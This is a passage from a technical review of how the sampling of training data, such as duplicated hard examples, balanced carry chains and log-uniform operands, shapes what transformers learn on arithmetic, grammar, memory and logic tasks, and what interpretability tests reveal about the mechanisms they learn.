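3. Add a second copy of every example in the cluster with the higher average loss.
4. Restart from the original weights and train on the enlarged dataset.

The method is based on an analysis of a two-layer network trained on artificial data with two features. The slow feature appears in every example, while the fast one is stronger but appears in only a fraction α of them. Nguyen and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns the fast feature first if its strength times α^(1/3) exceeds the strength of the slow feature. Strength therefore matters more than frequency, so the network learns the fast feature first even if it appears in only one in eight examples, provided it is more than twice as strong as the slow one.

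In the artificial data, 10% of examples lack the fast feature. Copying these once raises their share to 18%, which is still far too small to change the feature the network learns first. The copies matter more later in training, once the network confidently classifies the examples that have the fast feature. Most of the remaining gradient then comes from the examples that lack it, and copying nearly doubles their share of the data.

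On five standard image datasets, USEFUL copied between 30% and 60% of the training examples and lowered the test error on all five, even though the test data kept its original distribution. USEFUL also improved results when combined with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where small changes do not raise the loss much. USEFUL takes 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary training, and SAM takes twice as long. Copying randomly chosen examples worked considerably less well, so longer training does not explain the gain.

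USEFUL suits a large group of neglected examples better than a very rare one. Copying every ten-digit sum with a chain of length 6 or more would still produce only one such sum in about every 22 batches of 1,000, compared with 455 in every balanced batch.

### Extending the method to language models

In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to language models. They used MathInstruct, a collection of about 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions. First, they trained a model with 70 million parameters on a third of a pass through the data and recorded its loss on every example at five points during that training. They then split the examples into two clusters according to how their losses changed, and copied the cluster with the higher average loss, which raised its share of the training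 set from about 38% to 55%.

Four larger models, with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, were then trained on the enlarged set. Their accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was up to 18% higher in relative terms than with the original data, so a score of 20% would rise to at most 23.6%. The weakest models gained the most. For each model, Gangavarapu and colleagues reported scores from whichever checkpoint in the last pass had the highest average accuracy on these same benchmarks, which probably makes all the scores slightly too high.

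With equal amounts of training, copying the same number of random examples gave about the same result as copying none, and copying easy examples made the model worse. The gain therefore came from which examples the model saw more often. Neither this method nor USEFUL deliberately shows the model the copied examples first.

The researchers also used a language model to write new versions of the hard problems. Training on these helped less than duplicating the originals, perhaps because only about half of the new versions fell into the hard cluster. Combining the duplicates with the new versions worked best.

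Gangavarapu and colleagues attribute the gains to a weaker simplicity bias. Their most direct evidence comes from a simplified transformer that learns linear regression. Its loss falls in sudden drops, one for each feature it learns, and copying the hard examples spaced these drops more evenly. For the language models, the evidence is benchmark accuracy, which could also rise because the copied problems resemble the test problems.

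## Addition and other arithmetic when rare cases are sampled evenly

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained some transformers on random sums and others on sums with balanced carry chains, then tested them on 50-digit numbers, which were longer than those in training. On problems with the longest possible carry chain, networks that wrote the leading digit first failed after random training but did well after balanced training. This is the closest research on addition has come to a controlled test of sampling. Other arithmetic experiments show that number layout and network depth can matter at least as much.

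### Index hints and the order of the answer

The two digits in a column appear at different positions depending on how long the numbers are, so Zhou and colleagues added index hints, markers that show each digit's column. With hints, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 = a9b1, and the network can match digits by their markers instead of counting positions.

They also compared two orders for the answer. In reversed order (b1a9), the network can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. If that column's digits sum to nine, an answer digit of 0 means a carry arrived and moved on, while a 9 means none arrived. A long chain of carries only requires repeating this step more times.

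In forward order, the network writes the leading digit first. Inside a chain, it can still use the answer digit it just wrote. If that digit shows that its column received a carry, the next column down must have sent one, and if that next column sums to nine, it must have received a carry too. The digit at the top of the chain is the difficult one, because it depends on every column down to the one where the carry starts.

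### Random and balanced carry chains

Zhou and colleagues used easy-carry test problems, which had random digits, and hard-carry test problems, which had the longest possible carry chain. In the hard-carry problems, the units digits summed to ten or more and the digits in each remaining column summed to nine.

After training on random sums with index hints, networks using either order generalised well to easy-carry problems with 50 digits. This doesn't require the general algorithm, since a rule that looks back four columns gets about 99.8% of random 50-digit sums right. Most of the reversed-order networks also solved the hard-carry problems perfectly once the training numbers went beyond 40 digits, but the forward-order networks did not generalise to them at all.

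The balanced sampler chooses the length of the carry chain before it chooses both numbers:

1. Draw the first number.
2. Draw a chain length between zero and the length of that number, with every length equally likely.
3. Place the chain at a random position.
4. Choose the second number so that the chain appears there.

For 45-digit numbers, a carry chain of length 10 or more occurs in about one random problem in 60 million, but in about 78% of balanced problems. The forward-order networks trained on balanced problems also generalised to 50-digit hard-carry problems.

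The architecture and format stayed the same, and each setting had 20 runs, so a few lucky starting weights can't explain the difference. The samplers also differ in how they construct the pairs. The random sampler draws the lengths of the two numbers separately, while the balanced one builds the second number around the chain. This seems unlikely to account for such a large effect.

It is less clear what the forward-order networks learned. The test chains were longer than any in training, which rules out checking a fixed number of columns and then assuming no carry. But a rule that assumes a carry when those columns all sum to nine would get every hard-carry problem right, however few columns it checked. As the earlier calculation for ten-digit sums showed, balanced chains favor this assumption.

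Zhou and colleagues also tested the balanced networks on random sums, where the assumption is sometimes wrong. A network that relied on it with two columns of look-back would fail on about 20% of random 50-digit sums, which should be easy to notice. With four columns, it would fail on only about 0.2%, so a better test would use long runs of nines that no carry enters. They did not examine the internal states of their addition networks, so the result shows that generalisation changed but not how the networks compute their answers.

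### Balancing the number of digits and carries

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on sums of numbers with up to three digits, using samplers that balanced the problems by number of digits or number of carries. The digit sampler's 10,000 examples were all 100 sums of two single digits, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, so short numbers appeared more often than they would under uniform sampling. The carry sampler produced about 2,500 problems with each possible number of carries, from zero to three.

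Balancing the training set generally improved accuracy. Models trained on randomly sampled problems did fairly poorly even on two-digit sums, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a lack of examples. Only about 100 of 10,000 random problems have both numbers below 100, compared with 1,000 in the set that favours short numbers.

These results provide little evidence about long carry chains, since a sum like 999 + 999 has three carries but no chain longer than one column. About 14% of random three-digit sums have three carries, and balancing raises this to 25%. If the problems within each group are otherwise random, the share with a chain of length 3 rises only from 0.45% to about 0.8%. The network was therefore trained on more carries, but very few of the additional ones depended on distant columns.

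Lee and colleagues then kept the digits and carries balanced and changed the answer format. The network scored 87.18% when it wrote the leading digit first (the plain format) and 99.97% when it wrote the units first (the reversed format). Accuracy in the reversed format was near-perfect with about 2,500 examples, while accuracy in the plain format levelled off at slightly over 85% even with 10,000. Sampling can't explain this difference, since the training data was balanced in the same way for both formats. But digit order may not explain all of it, because only the reversed examples had a marker at each end.

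Balancing was unnecessary for the smaller task of two-digit addition, which the network learned almost perfectly from about 1,500 randomly chosen sums out of 10,000 possible ones. In another test, the network still got nearly all three-digit sums right in the reversed format when half of all the numbers were missing from training. When training instead left out the digit 5 in the units position, accuracy on problems with a 5 there fell to 66%. The network handled new combinations of familiar digits much better than a digit it had never seen in that position.

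In Lee and colleagues' experiments, which had no index hints, reversed answers and balanced carries were not enough for the network to learn a method that works for numbers of any length. When training included every length up to a maximum except one, the network performed poorly on the missing length. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned a mapping tied to the lengths in its training data.

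### Enriched data and a second layer

The early networks described in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* failed on cascades, the paper's term for carries that pass through columns summing to nine. For example, a one-layer network answered 555 + 446 with 901 instead of 1001. It made 12,621 errors in a million five-digit sums, or 1.26%. That is close to the 1.35% error rate expected from the two-column heuristic, assuming the test problems were random.

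To create more cascades, the researchers changed randomly chosen digits in one of the two numbers so that those columns summed to nine. Unlike the sampler that places whole carry chains, this method doesn't set whether a carry enters the run of nines. If the column below the run is random, a carry enters about half the time, so always assuming a carry works no better than always assuming none, and the network has to use the column below the run.

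Networks with two layers and three attention heads per layer became far more accurate on the enriched data. For every number length from 5 to 13 digits, they made at most three errors in a million sums. The 14-digit network made 199 errors and the 15-digit one made 10.

This improvement combines a change of data with a change of architecture. In the paper, adding more cascades sped up training but did not lower the final loss. Adding more heads to a single layer didn't lower it either, nor did using two layers with two heads each. The smallest design that reduced the loss substantially had two layers with three heads.

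Elsewhere, the paper says the enriched data lowered the loss. Both statements could be true if a one-layer network was too small to use the extra cascades but a larger one could. To check this, the researchers would need to train the two-layer design on random sums alone, and the paper's results don't include that comparison. They would also need several runs, since two subtraction networks with the same design and training length made 2 and 3,889 errors in a million, apparently because they started from different random weights.

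*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) provides some evidence that depth matters even without special sampling. Kruthoff trained networks on a random selection of three-digit sums with answers below 1,000. One-layer networks never reached perfect accuracy, but all six two-layer networks did. The first layer mostly added the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer determined where a carry was needed, and the rest of that layer added it. When Kruthoff disabled this last part, digits that needed a carry were one too low 86% to 100% of the time.

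However, limiting the answers to numbers below 1,000 limits carry chains to a length of 2, and chains of that length occur in about 4% of the problems. The two-column heuristic gets every problem right, so perfect accuracy does not show that the networks had learned the general algorithm. To add longer numbers, they needed either a few longer examples in training or further training afterwards.

### How the accurate addition networks carry

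The researchers who trained networks on extra carry cascades also worked out how the accurate networks handle them. The method labels each column 1 if it always sends a carry, 0 if it never does, and U, for uncertain, if its digits sum to nine.

To resolve a U, the network checks the columns to its right, one at a time, until it finds one labeled 0 or 1. In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens are both U and the units are 1, so a carry reaches the thousands. The units column can't receive a carry, so it counts as 0 if its digits sum to nine. This procedure is exact for every number that fits in the network's input.

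Accuracy on random ten-digit sums doesn't show that a network uses this procedure, because a rule that looks back only seven columns would probably do just as well. The researchers therefore tested the networks' internal states.

They first identified which attention heads and other components appeared to do each step, then tested the network without the rest. In one five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the outputs of the others with their averages. The network retained 94% of its original accuracy. With 48 randomly chosen components instead, it got nothing right. In a harsher test of the original 48, they replaced the other components' outputs with those from different problems, and the network retained 62% of its original accuracy.

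*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* also reports activation patching on four networks, in which an internal state was replaced with one from another problem. The replacement changed only the answer digit that depended on the deciding carry, and only when that carry differed between the two problems. Removing a single component often had little effect because other components held the same information, so the researchers also had to test groups of components.

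This is strong evidence that the four networks compute and use carries that pass through several columns. An automated search found the same basic parts in all 27 accurate networks that could add, but it gives weaker evidence about how those parts work together. The tests do not identify which component chooses the deciding column. They also don't show that enriched data caused the networks to learn this method, because the researchers did not compare these networks with equally large ones trained on random sums.

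### Which common divisors a network learns

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, changed the sampling in a task without carry chains. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both, so for 160 and 120 it is 40. For two random numbers, it equals k with probability 6/(π²k²), which is about 61% for 1, 0.6% for 10 and 0.006% for 100.

Charton trained four-layer transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million. With numbers written in base 10, the best network scored 84.7% on random pairs. But on a test with equal numbers of problems for each divisor from 1 to 100, it reliably recognised only 13 divisors.

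He compared the network's inputs and outputs and found a simple rule that accounted for nearly all its answers. The network behaved as if it had a list of divisors and chose the largest one that divided both numbers. In base 10, the list contained products of 2s and 5s, and a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by one of these. When the correct answer was 15, the network therefore answered 5.

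Charton tried several ways of making rare cases more common. In one, he drew 5% of the training examples so that all divisors from 1 to 100 were equally likely. With numbers written in base 30, the network recognised 27 divisors after 175 rounds of training, compared with 660 rounds on random pairs, but the final number of divisors was the same. Sampling 5% of the examples this way did not help in much larger bases.

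Two larger changes, log-uniform outcomes and log-uniform operands, affected the final list. With log-uniform outcomes, a divisor of k appears with probability proportional to 1/k, so large divisors are still rare but much less so. With log-uniform operands, one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit numbers. The table shows how many divisors up to 100 the best network recognised in each setting.

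| Number base | Random pairs | Log-uniform outcomes | Log-uniform operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| 211 | 1 | 18 | 41 |
| 2,023 | 16 | 11 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 62 | 56 |

In base 10, the small numbers helped far more than the additional large divisors, even though the small numbers didn't change how often each divisor occurred. In 11% of the log-uniform examples, both numbers were below 100, which almost never happens with random pairs. Charton suggests that networks benefit from simple examples they can memorise, as children do when they learn multiplication tables. The mixture stayed the same throughout training, so this was not a curriculum. The result for base 2,023 shows that making rare answers more common can be unhelpful.

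The best networks, trained with both log-uniform operands and log-uniform outcomes, recognised 91 divisors. Their answers still followed the same rule, with a longer list of divisors. The new sampling therefore made the rule right in many more cases, but there was no sign that the networks had switched to a general method such as Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor by repeated division. When Charton made all divisors equally common, the rule no longer fully described the networks' answers. This could mean they had learned a different computation, but it isn't evidence that the computation was more general.

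### Multiplication with the same data in two formats

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, from October 2026, helps check how much balanced data matters. The researchers trained networks with 4.8 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. They used two versions of the task, a compact one with the digits directly next to each other and a spaced one with a space token between digits. Both versions used a million examples in which every number of carries was well represented.

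The compact network got 1% of the products completely right. Three spaced networks with different random seeds got 89%, 80% and 78%. The compact network trained for 200,000 steps, twice as long as the spaced ones, but never produced the middle digits of the answer reliably. Balanced data was therefore not enough for learning multiplication in the compact format.

There was only one compact run, but it differed from the spaced runs by more than 75 percentage points, much more than the spaced runs differed from one another. A more important limitation is that the researchers did not train either version on random products. The spaced network might have done just as well without balancing, or balancing might have been necessary but not enough on its own.

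Spaces could help because a transformer predicts each token from its internal state at the position before it. In the compact format, that position usually holds the previous digit, so the same state has to represent one digit while predicting another. In the spaced format, the position before each digit holds a space, so the state there doesn't also have to represent a digit. Spaces could also help by giving the network more positions in which to compute. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

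### A carry stored as an angle

Carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1. In these problems, up to 30 could enter a column. The answer digit in that column is the last digit of

column sum + incoming carry,

where the column sum is the total of the digit products that belong there.

The researchers plotted the internal states at the spaces before the answer digits and found that they formed rings. For the fourth digit from the right, a state's position on the ring corresponded to the size of the incoming carry. Problems with many different carries filled most of the ring, while problems without carries occupied a short arc. By the last layer, the states were grouped by answer digit instead.

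The researchers used activation patching to test whether the network uses the carry, since a pattern like this does not prove that it does. They paired each problem with another that had a different incoming carry and, where possible, the same column sum. For example, if the column sum is 47 in both problems, an incoming carry of 10 gives 57 and an answer digit of 7, while a carry of 5 gives 52 and a digit of 2. If replacing the state from the first problem with that from the second changes the digit from 7 to 2, the network's answer depends on something in that state that reflects the carry.

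For the fourth digit from the right, replacing the state at the space changed the answer as predicted in 46% of cases after the third of the six layers, 67% after the fourth, and 84% after the fifth. A similar test on the next digit to the left, with replacements in every layer, showed that the problems had to be matched. Averaged states from matched problems produced the predicted answer 85–95% of the time, compared with about 10% for unmatched ones.

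The network stored carries in different places. For the fifth digit from the right, the relevant information first appeared at the space before the neighbouring digit and later moved to the fifth digit's own space. For several middle digits, replacing the state at one space only sometimes changed the answer.

The test also doesn't show whether the state contains the incoming carry or the total of the carry and the column sum. The two problems have the same column sum, so a successful replacement could transfer either one. In both cases, the network has computed something that depends on the carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* contrasts this with the heuristics that other researchers found in pretrained language models, but its experiments can't show whether the format or the balanced data accounts for the difference.

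### Separating sampling from format and architecture

Most of these experiments changed the sampling or examined the network's internal states, but not both in a way that connects the two.

| Study | Did sampling change on its own? | Did format change on its own? | Causal tests inside the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Almost | Yes | No, for addition |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Almost | No |
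| *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* | In early designs only | Small changes only | Yes |
| Charton | Yes | Yes, by changing the base | No |
| *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* | No | Yes, with one compact run | Yes |

Changing the sampling had the clearest effect when a network could represent the rule but random data rarely required it. Forward addition with index hints is the best example. Format and architecture affect how hard that rule is to represent and learn. In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) trained simple networks on mathematically valid alternatives to ordinary carrying and found that how well the networks learned a carry rule was closely related to its structure.

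For forward addition, the missing experiment would train identical two-layer networks on random and enriched sums, with the same number of examples and several random seeds. It would then apply the same patching tests to both groups, including on long runs of nines with and without an incoming carry. If only the networks trained on enriched sums used a carry that passed through the whole run, sampling would have changed how the networks add as well as how they score. The equivalent experiment for multiplication needs four groups, one for each combination of random or balanced products and compact or spaced format.

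## Rare cases in grammar, memory, logic and language-model training

In most English sentences, the verb agrees with the nearest noun before it. A rule that uses only that noun fails on "the keys to the cabinet are here", where "cabinet" comes between the subject and the verb. Like the two-column heuristic for addition, the rule fails when the answer depends on something further back. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) call it the linear rule in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. The hierarchical rule uses the sentence's structure to find the subject.

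### Grammar tasks that fit two rules

Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial English with a vocabulary of 72 words. One task was to change a sentence from past to present tense, and the other was to turn a statement into a question. For questions, the linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does") to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary.

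| Input | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | … smile. | … smiles. |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The training examples for these tasks contained no sentences like the ones in the table. Both rules gave the right answer on every training example, so the linear rule, unlike the two-column heuristic, had no exceptions in training. Every network scored 100% on new sentences of the same kind as the training examples. To find out which rule a network had learned, the researchers tested it on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. The hierarchical rule scores 100% on these sentences and the linear rule scores 0%.

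Which rule the networks learned depended on centre-embedded sentences, which have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, so the subject stays next to its verb. Centre-embedded questions would have revealed the hierarchical rule, so for the question task Qin and colleagues varied the other training examples, which were statements that the network simply copied. When none of these statements were centre-embedded, the networks didn't learn the hierarchical rule with any of the 50 random seeds. When all of them were, the networks strongly favoured it.

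So examples from one task changed the rule that networks used in another. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the information needed to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the previous word or two is enough to predict the verb. To predict the verb after an embedded clause of varying length, the network has to keep track of the main subject, which also lets it find the main verb of a question.

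For the tense task, they varied the share of centre-embedded sentences directly, keeping the total number of examples fixed. With 5%, most networks scored below chance on right-branching test sentences and about at chance on centre-embedded ones. With 50%, most networks got both kinds right. The additional centre-embedded sentences made the hierarchical rule more useful for predicting text, even though they were all consistent with the linear rule. Adding long carry chains is different, because the two-column heuristic gets those wrong.

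### Mixtures that give different rules

Small changes to the copied statements greatly changed how the networks handled questions. When Qin and colleagues replaced 1% of 50,000 centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones, hierarchical answers became much less likely. With 99% right-branching statements, the networks consistently learned the linear rule. Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded statements, about 500 sentences, left the networks at roughly 25% accuracy, the level of guessing, so those few sentences were apparently enough to make them learn the linear rule.

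Mixtures between these extremes often made training unstable. The researchers tested each network every 2,000 steps and averaged the absolute change in accuracy between consecutive tests. Over 300,000 steps, a network that rises steadily from 0% to 100% averages less than 1 percentage point, while one that swings between 20% and 80% at every test averages 60. The stable networks ended at 0% or 100% whatever the mixture. With 10% right-branching statements, some seeds settled on one rule and some on the other, while many more kept switching. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed perfect throughout.

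Both rules give the same loss on the training questions, so those questions could not determine which rule a network learns. Qin and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between the two kinds of statement, each of which favours a different rule. Averaging over seeds would hide this. If half the networks follow each rule, their mean accuracy is 50%, even though no single network has that accuracy.

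The variety of the sentences mattered as well as their number. Two sentences have the same syntax tree if one can be turned into the other by swapping words without changing how they group together, as with "my zebra likes your dog" and "her unicorn sees the walrus". Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 centre-embedded statements in the training set and varied only how many different trees they had:

- With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable, but the networks did not apply either rule consistently.
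- With 5 to 20 trees, accuracy swung up and down.
- With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

When all the copied statements had the same syntax tree, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with the same or a similar tree and guessed on the rest. Adding thousands of hard examples therefore helped little if they were all hard in the same way. A sampler for carry chains might have a similar problem if it always placed the chain in the same columns.

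The study measured only behaviour. The sharp split between 0% and 100% makes it likely that each stable network followed a single rule. Other tests, such as retraining only the last layer, could help show whether networks that used the linear rule also contained the information needed for the hierarchical one.

### Remembering one bit

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies a task that requires remembering a single bit. Each sequence is a list of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The instruction w writes the bit to memory, i means the bit should be ignored, and r must be followed by the stored bit. After "w 0 i 1 i 0 r", the next bit must be 0, because the only write stored a 0. A two-layer transformer can represent this rule exactly.

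The training sequences had 256 instructions, of which about 80% were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. An earlier read also shows the stored bit, so the network only has to look back past the ignores immediately before the current read. The chance that at least 50 ignores come just before a read, if the read is far enough into the sequence, is

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000.

The 160,000 training sequences would contain only about 50 such reads among more than four million. Liu and colleagues tested the networks on sparse sequences, in which 98% of instructions are ignores and the same chance is 36%. They also tested them on dense sequences with only 10% ignores, where the network has to pick the latest of many writes.

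The main network had six layers and 19 million parameters. It made no errors on sequences like those in training, but it made occasional errors on the sparse and dense ones, at rates that varied widely across 500 training runs and even between checkpoints of the same run. An LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained on a twentieth as many sequences, made no errors in any of 100 runs, though its built-in memory suits this task particularly well. The training data therefore contained enough information to learn the rule, and a different architecture learned it without additional rare cases.

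The transformers got most long gaps right and also made errors in dense sequences. A heuristic with a short look-back would fail on nearly half of the long gaps and on none of the short ones, so it doesn't seem to explain these errors. Liu and colleagues suggest several possible causes, one of which is that attention spreads over too many positions. An attention head gives each position a weight proportional to e raised to its score. If the right position scores 5 points more than every other, it receives 89% of the attention among 20 positions but only 23% among 500. Another possible cause is that the head puts most of its weight on the wrong write.

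### Rare sequences against other remedies

Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers to compare ways of reducing the errors. Training on an equal mixture of sequences with 10%, 90% and 98% ignores worked best by far. In 6 of 25 runs, they found no errors. Larger networks, longer training and more data of the original kind also helped, but the improvements were orders of magnitude smaller. Some changes that reduced errors on sparse sequences increased them on dense ones.

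Some remedies changed the training method but not the data. An extra loss term that pushed each head to attend to fewer positions reduced errors by about a factor of ten. Randomly switching off half of the embedding values during training also helped a lot on sparse sequences. Using fixed position markers instead of learned ones helped most on dense sequences. None of these changes reliably eliminated the errors on both tests.

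The networks trained on the mixture had one advantage in this comparison, because their training data included both test distributions, while the other networks had to extrapolate to proportions they had hardly seen. Researchers would need to test the mixture-trained networks on even longer gaps to find out whether they had learned a rule for gaps of any length. A perfect score also does not rule out rare errors. Each test contained about 350,000 reads, so a network that fails on one read in 120,000 would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

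Liu and colleagues measured only how rare sequences affected behaviour. They did not compare the attention of networks trained with and without these sequences, so the improvement could come from a new method of finding the latest write or from more precise use of the same method. They did examine attention in some networks trained on a simpler version of the task, with and without the extra loss term for attention. In one network trained with the term, a head attended to exactly the right write, as in the ideal solution. In another, sharper attention sometimes went to an early write that later ones had replaced.

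### Two samplers for the same logic problems

Researchers know which property makes a flip-flop sequence difficult and can sample accordingly, but logic problems may have too many such properties to list. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. For example, if Alice is smart and anyone smart is evil, then "Alice is evil" is true. A conclusion that can't be proved counts as false. Each problem has 5 to 30 attributes like "smart", up to four times as many rules, and a reasoning depth of 0 to 6 steps.

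BERT had enough capacity to solve these problems. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that one layer reads the problem and each later layer applies the rules once more. This version solved every problem with a depth of up to 10.

Long problems far outnumber short ones, so if the researchers had sampled uniformly from all possible problems, more than 99.99% of the sample would have had the maximum of 30 properties and 120 rules. They instead used two samplers, each of which can produce every problem in the class. The rules-first sampler (Rule-Priority) selects facts and rules at random and then computes the answer. The answers-first sampler (Label-Priority) sets which properties are true and then selects facts and rules that fit. They drew 80,000 problems of each depth from each sampler, so depth was balanced in both datasets.

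The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
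| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

BERT did well on problems from the sampler used in training and badly on deep problems from the other sampler. Training on problems from both seemed to fix this, but a small change to the answers-first sampler brought accuracy at depth 6 back down to 55.2%. So BERT did not learn a general algorithm, even though its training data was balanced by depth, the most obvious measure of difficulty, and had tens of thousands of examples at every depth.

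### Cues that come with the problem

Zhang and colleagues looked for properties of problems, such as the number of rules, that predict the answer without any reasoning. Adding a rule can make a conclusion provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. The correlation follows from logic itself, so any ordinary sampler will produce it, though its strength varies between samplers.

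To remove this cue, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. On answers-first problems of depth 6, a network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1%, compared with 57.3% for the network trained on the original data. The latter scored 95.5% on ordinary rules-first problems of that depth and 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had relied on the number of rules. They are probably right, but the balanced problems may also be slightly harder, because even the network trained on them scored 2.6 points lower on them than on ordinary problems.

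Removing several cues at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share p of the problems with some property are true, where p is above one half. A balanced sample can keep all the false ones and an equal number of true ones, which is 2(1 − p) of the total. To end up with as many problems as before, the sampler has to generate

1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. Among problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% are true, and balancing them takes about 5.5 times as many problems. Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule length raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. If they must also have 58 rules, the figures are 99.1% and 55.6. Other combinations could cost even more, and researchers also have to know about a cue before they can balance it.

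The calculation assumes that the sampler generates problems at random and discards most of them. A sampler that constructs the missing problems directly, as Zhou and colleagues did for carry chains, could avoid much of this waste, but it might also add new cues, as balanced carry chains do. The argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about unknown cues than as proof that balancing is impractical.

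It is also unclear whether every cue must be removed. A cue matters only if the network finds it easier to learn than the general algorithm and can lower the loss by using it. After the rule count was balanced, the network still did much worse on answers-first problems than on the kind it was trained on. It may have relied on the remaining cues, or gradient descent may have been unable to find the layer-by-layer method even with fewer cues available. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it examined only the trained network's behaviour, not its internal states. The hand-set weights show only that BERT could represent a correct method.

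### Rare tasks in language-model training

A language model learns many tasks at once, and the rare ones have to share its weights with the common ones. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied how this affects models of different sizes. Their explanation starts with a simple linear network that learns a mixture of separate tasks. Each task has several features, and the usefulness of a feature is

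how often the task appears × how much the feature lowers that task's loss.

They proved that the best solution for a network with N hidden neurons keeps the N most useful features. For example, suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each task's features lower its loss by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying by the common task's share gives its first four features a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's first feature has a usefulness of only 0.05, so a network with four neurons learns nothing about that task, and a network with five learns that one feature. If the rare task's share rises to 15%, its first feature becomes the third most useful, and three neurons are enough to learn it. In this model, a network can learn a rare task if either the network is made larger or the task is made more common.

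The theory also describes how a small network forgets. If two tasks share one neuron, each training step on the common task undoes part of what the neuron learned about the rare one. After G such steps, the share that remains is about

(1 − 2η)^G,

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, about 82% remains after 10 steps and 13% after 100. A larger network has enough neurons to learn the common tasks almost completely. Their gradients then become small and stop overwriting the rare task, so the network can build on what it learned from the previous example.

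In simulations with 32 tasks, only the wider networks learned tasks that made up as little as 0.25% of the data. Training for up to ten times as long did not improve the results.

### Making a task more common in real text

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with the OLMo design and roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of text. They added artificial tasks that ordinary text would not contain. They picked 100 random words and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these words and had to predict a third word that indicated whether the first number was smaller. In the modular addition task, it had to predict the word for the two numbers' sum modulo 100. They used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and half for testing.

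The tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. Over roughly 50,000 batches, the lowest rate gives about 5,000 examples, or one per training pair. Larger models could learn the tasks from rarer examples than smaller models could. For a given model size, raising the rate improved both training loss and test accuracy. On modular addition, only the larger models generalised, and only at the higher rates. They did so after a delay like the one in grokking.

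A separate experiment changed the timing of the comparison examples but not their total number. The model received one example in every batch, or 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones led to a higher loss, which is evidence that timing matters by itself. The result also suggests that spreading rare examples evenly through training is better than presenting them in widely separated blocks, at least when common tasks fill the gaps.

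Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more common might be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model. Their results support this possibility, but they did not compare the efficiency of the two approaches or measure what the model would lose if many rare tasks became more common at once. The claim that small models would never learn the rarest tasks, however long they trained, is less certain for language models than for the simulations. It depends on extrapolated scaling curves, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test language models trained far beyond the usual length.

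### Changes inside the models

This study measured both behaviour and internal mechanism. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the researchers found one direction in the first layer's internal state that ordered the words by their secret numbers. They replaced a word's position along this direction with another word's, a narrower form of activation patching. In 96% of cases, the answer changed to match the other word's number, so the model was using the ordering to make its comparisons. For modular addition, they counted wave patterns like those in other networks that have learned this task. This is weaker evidence because they did not intervene on the patterns.

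They then looked for the same features in models trained with different task frequencies. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on more examples of the task developed the features sooner, and the features usually appeared together with high test accuracy.

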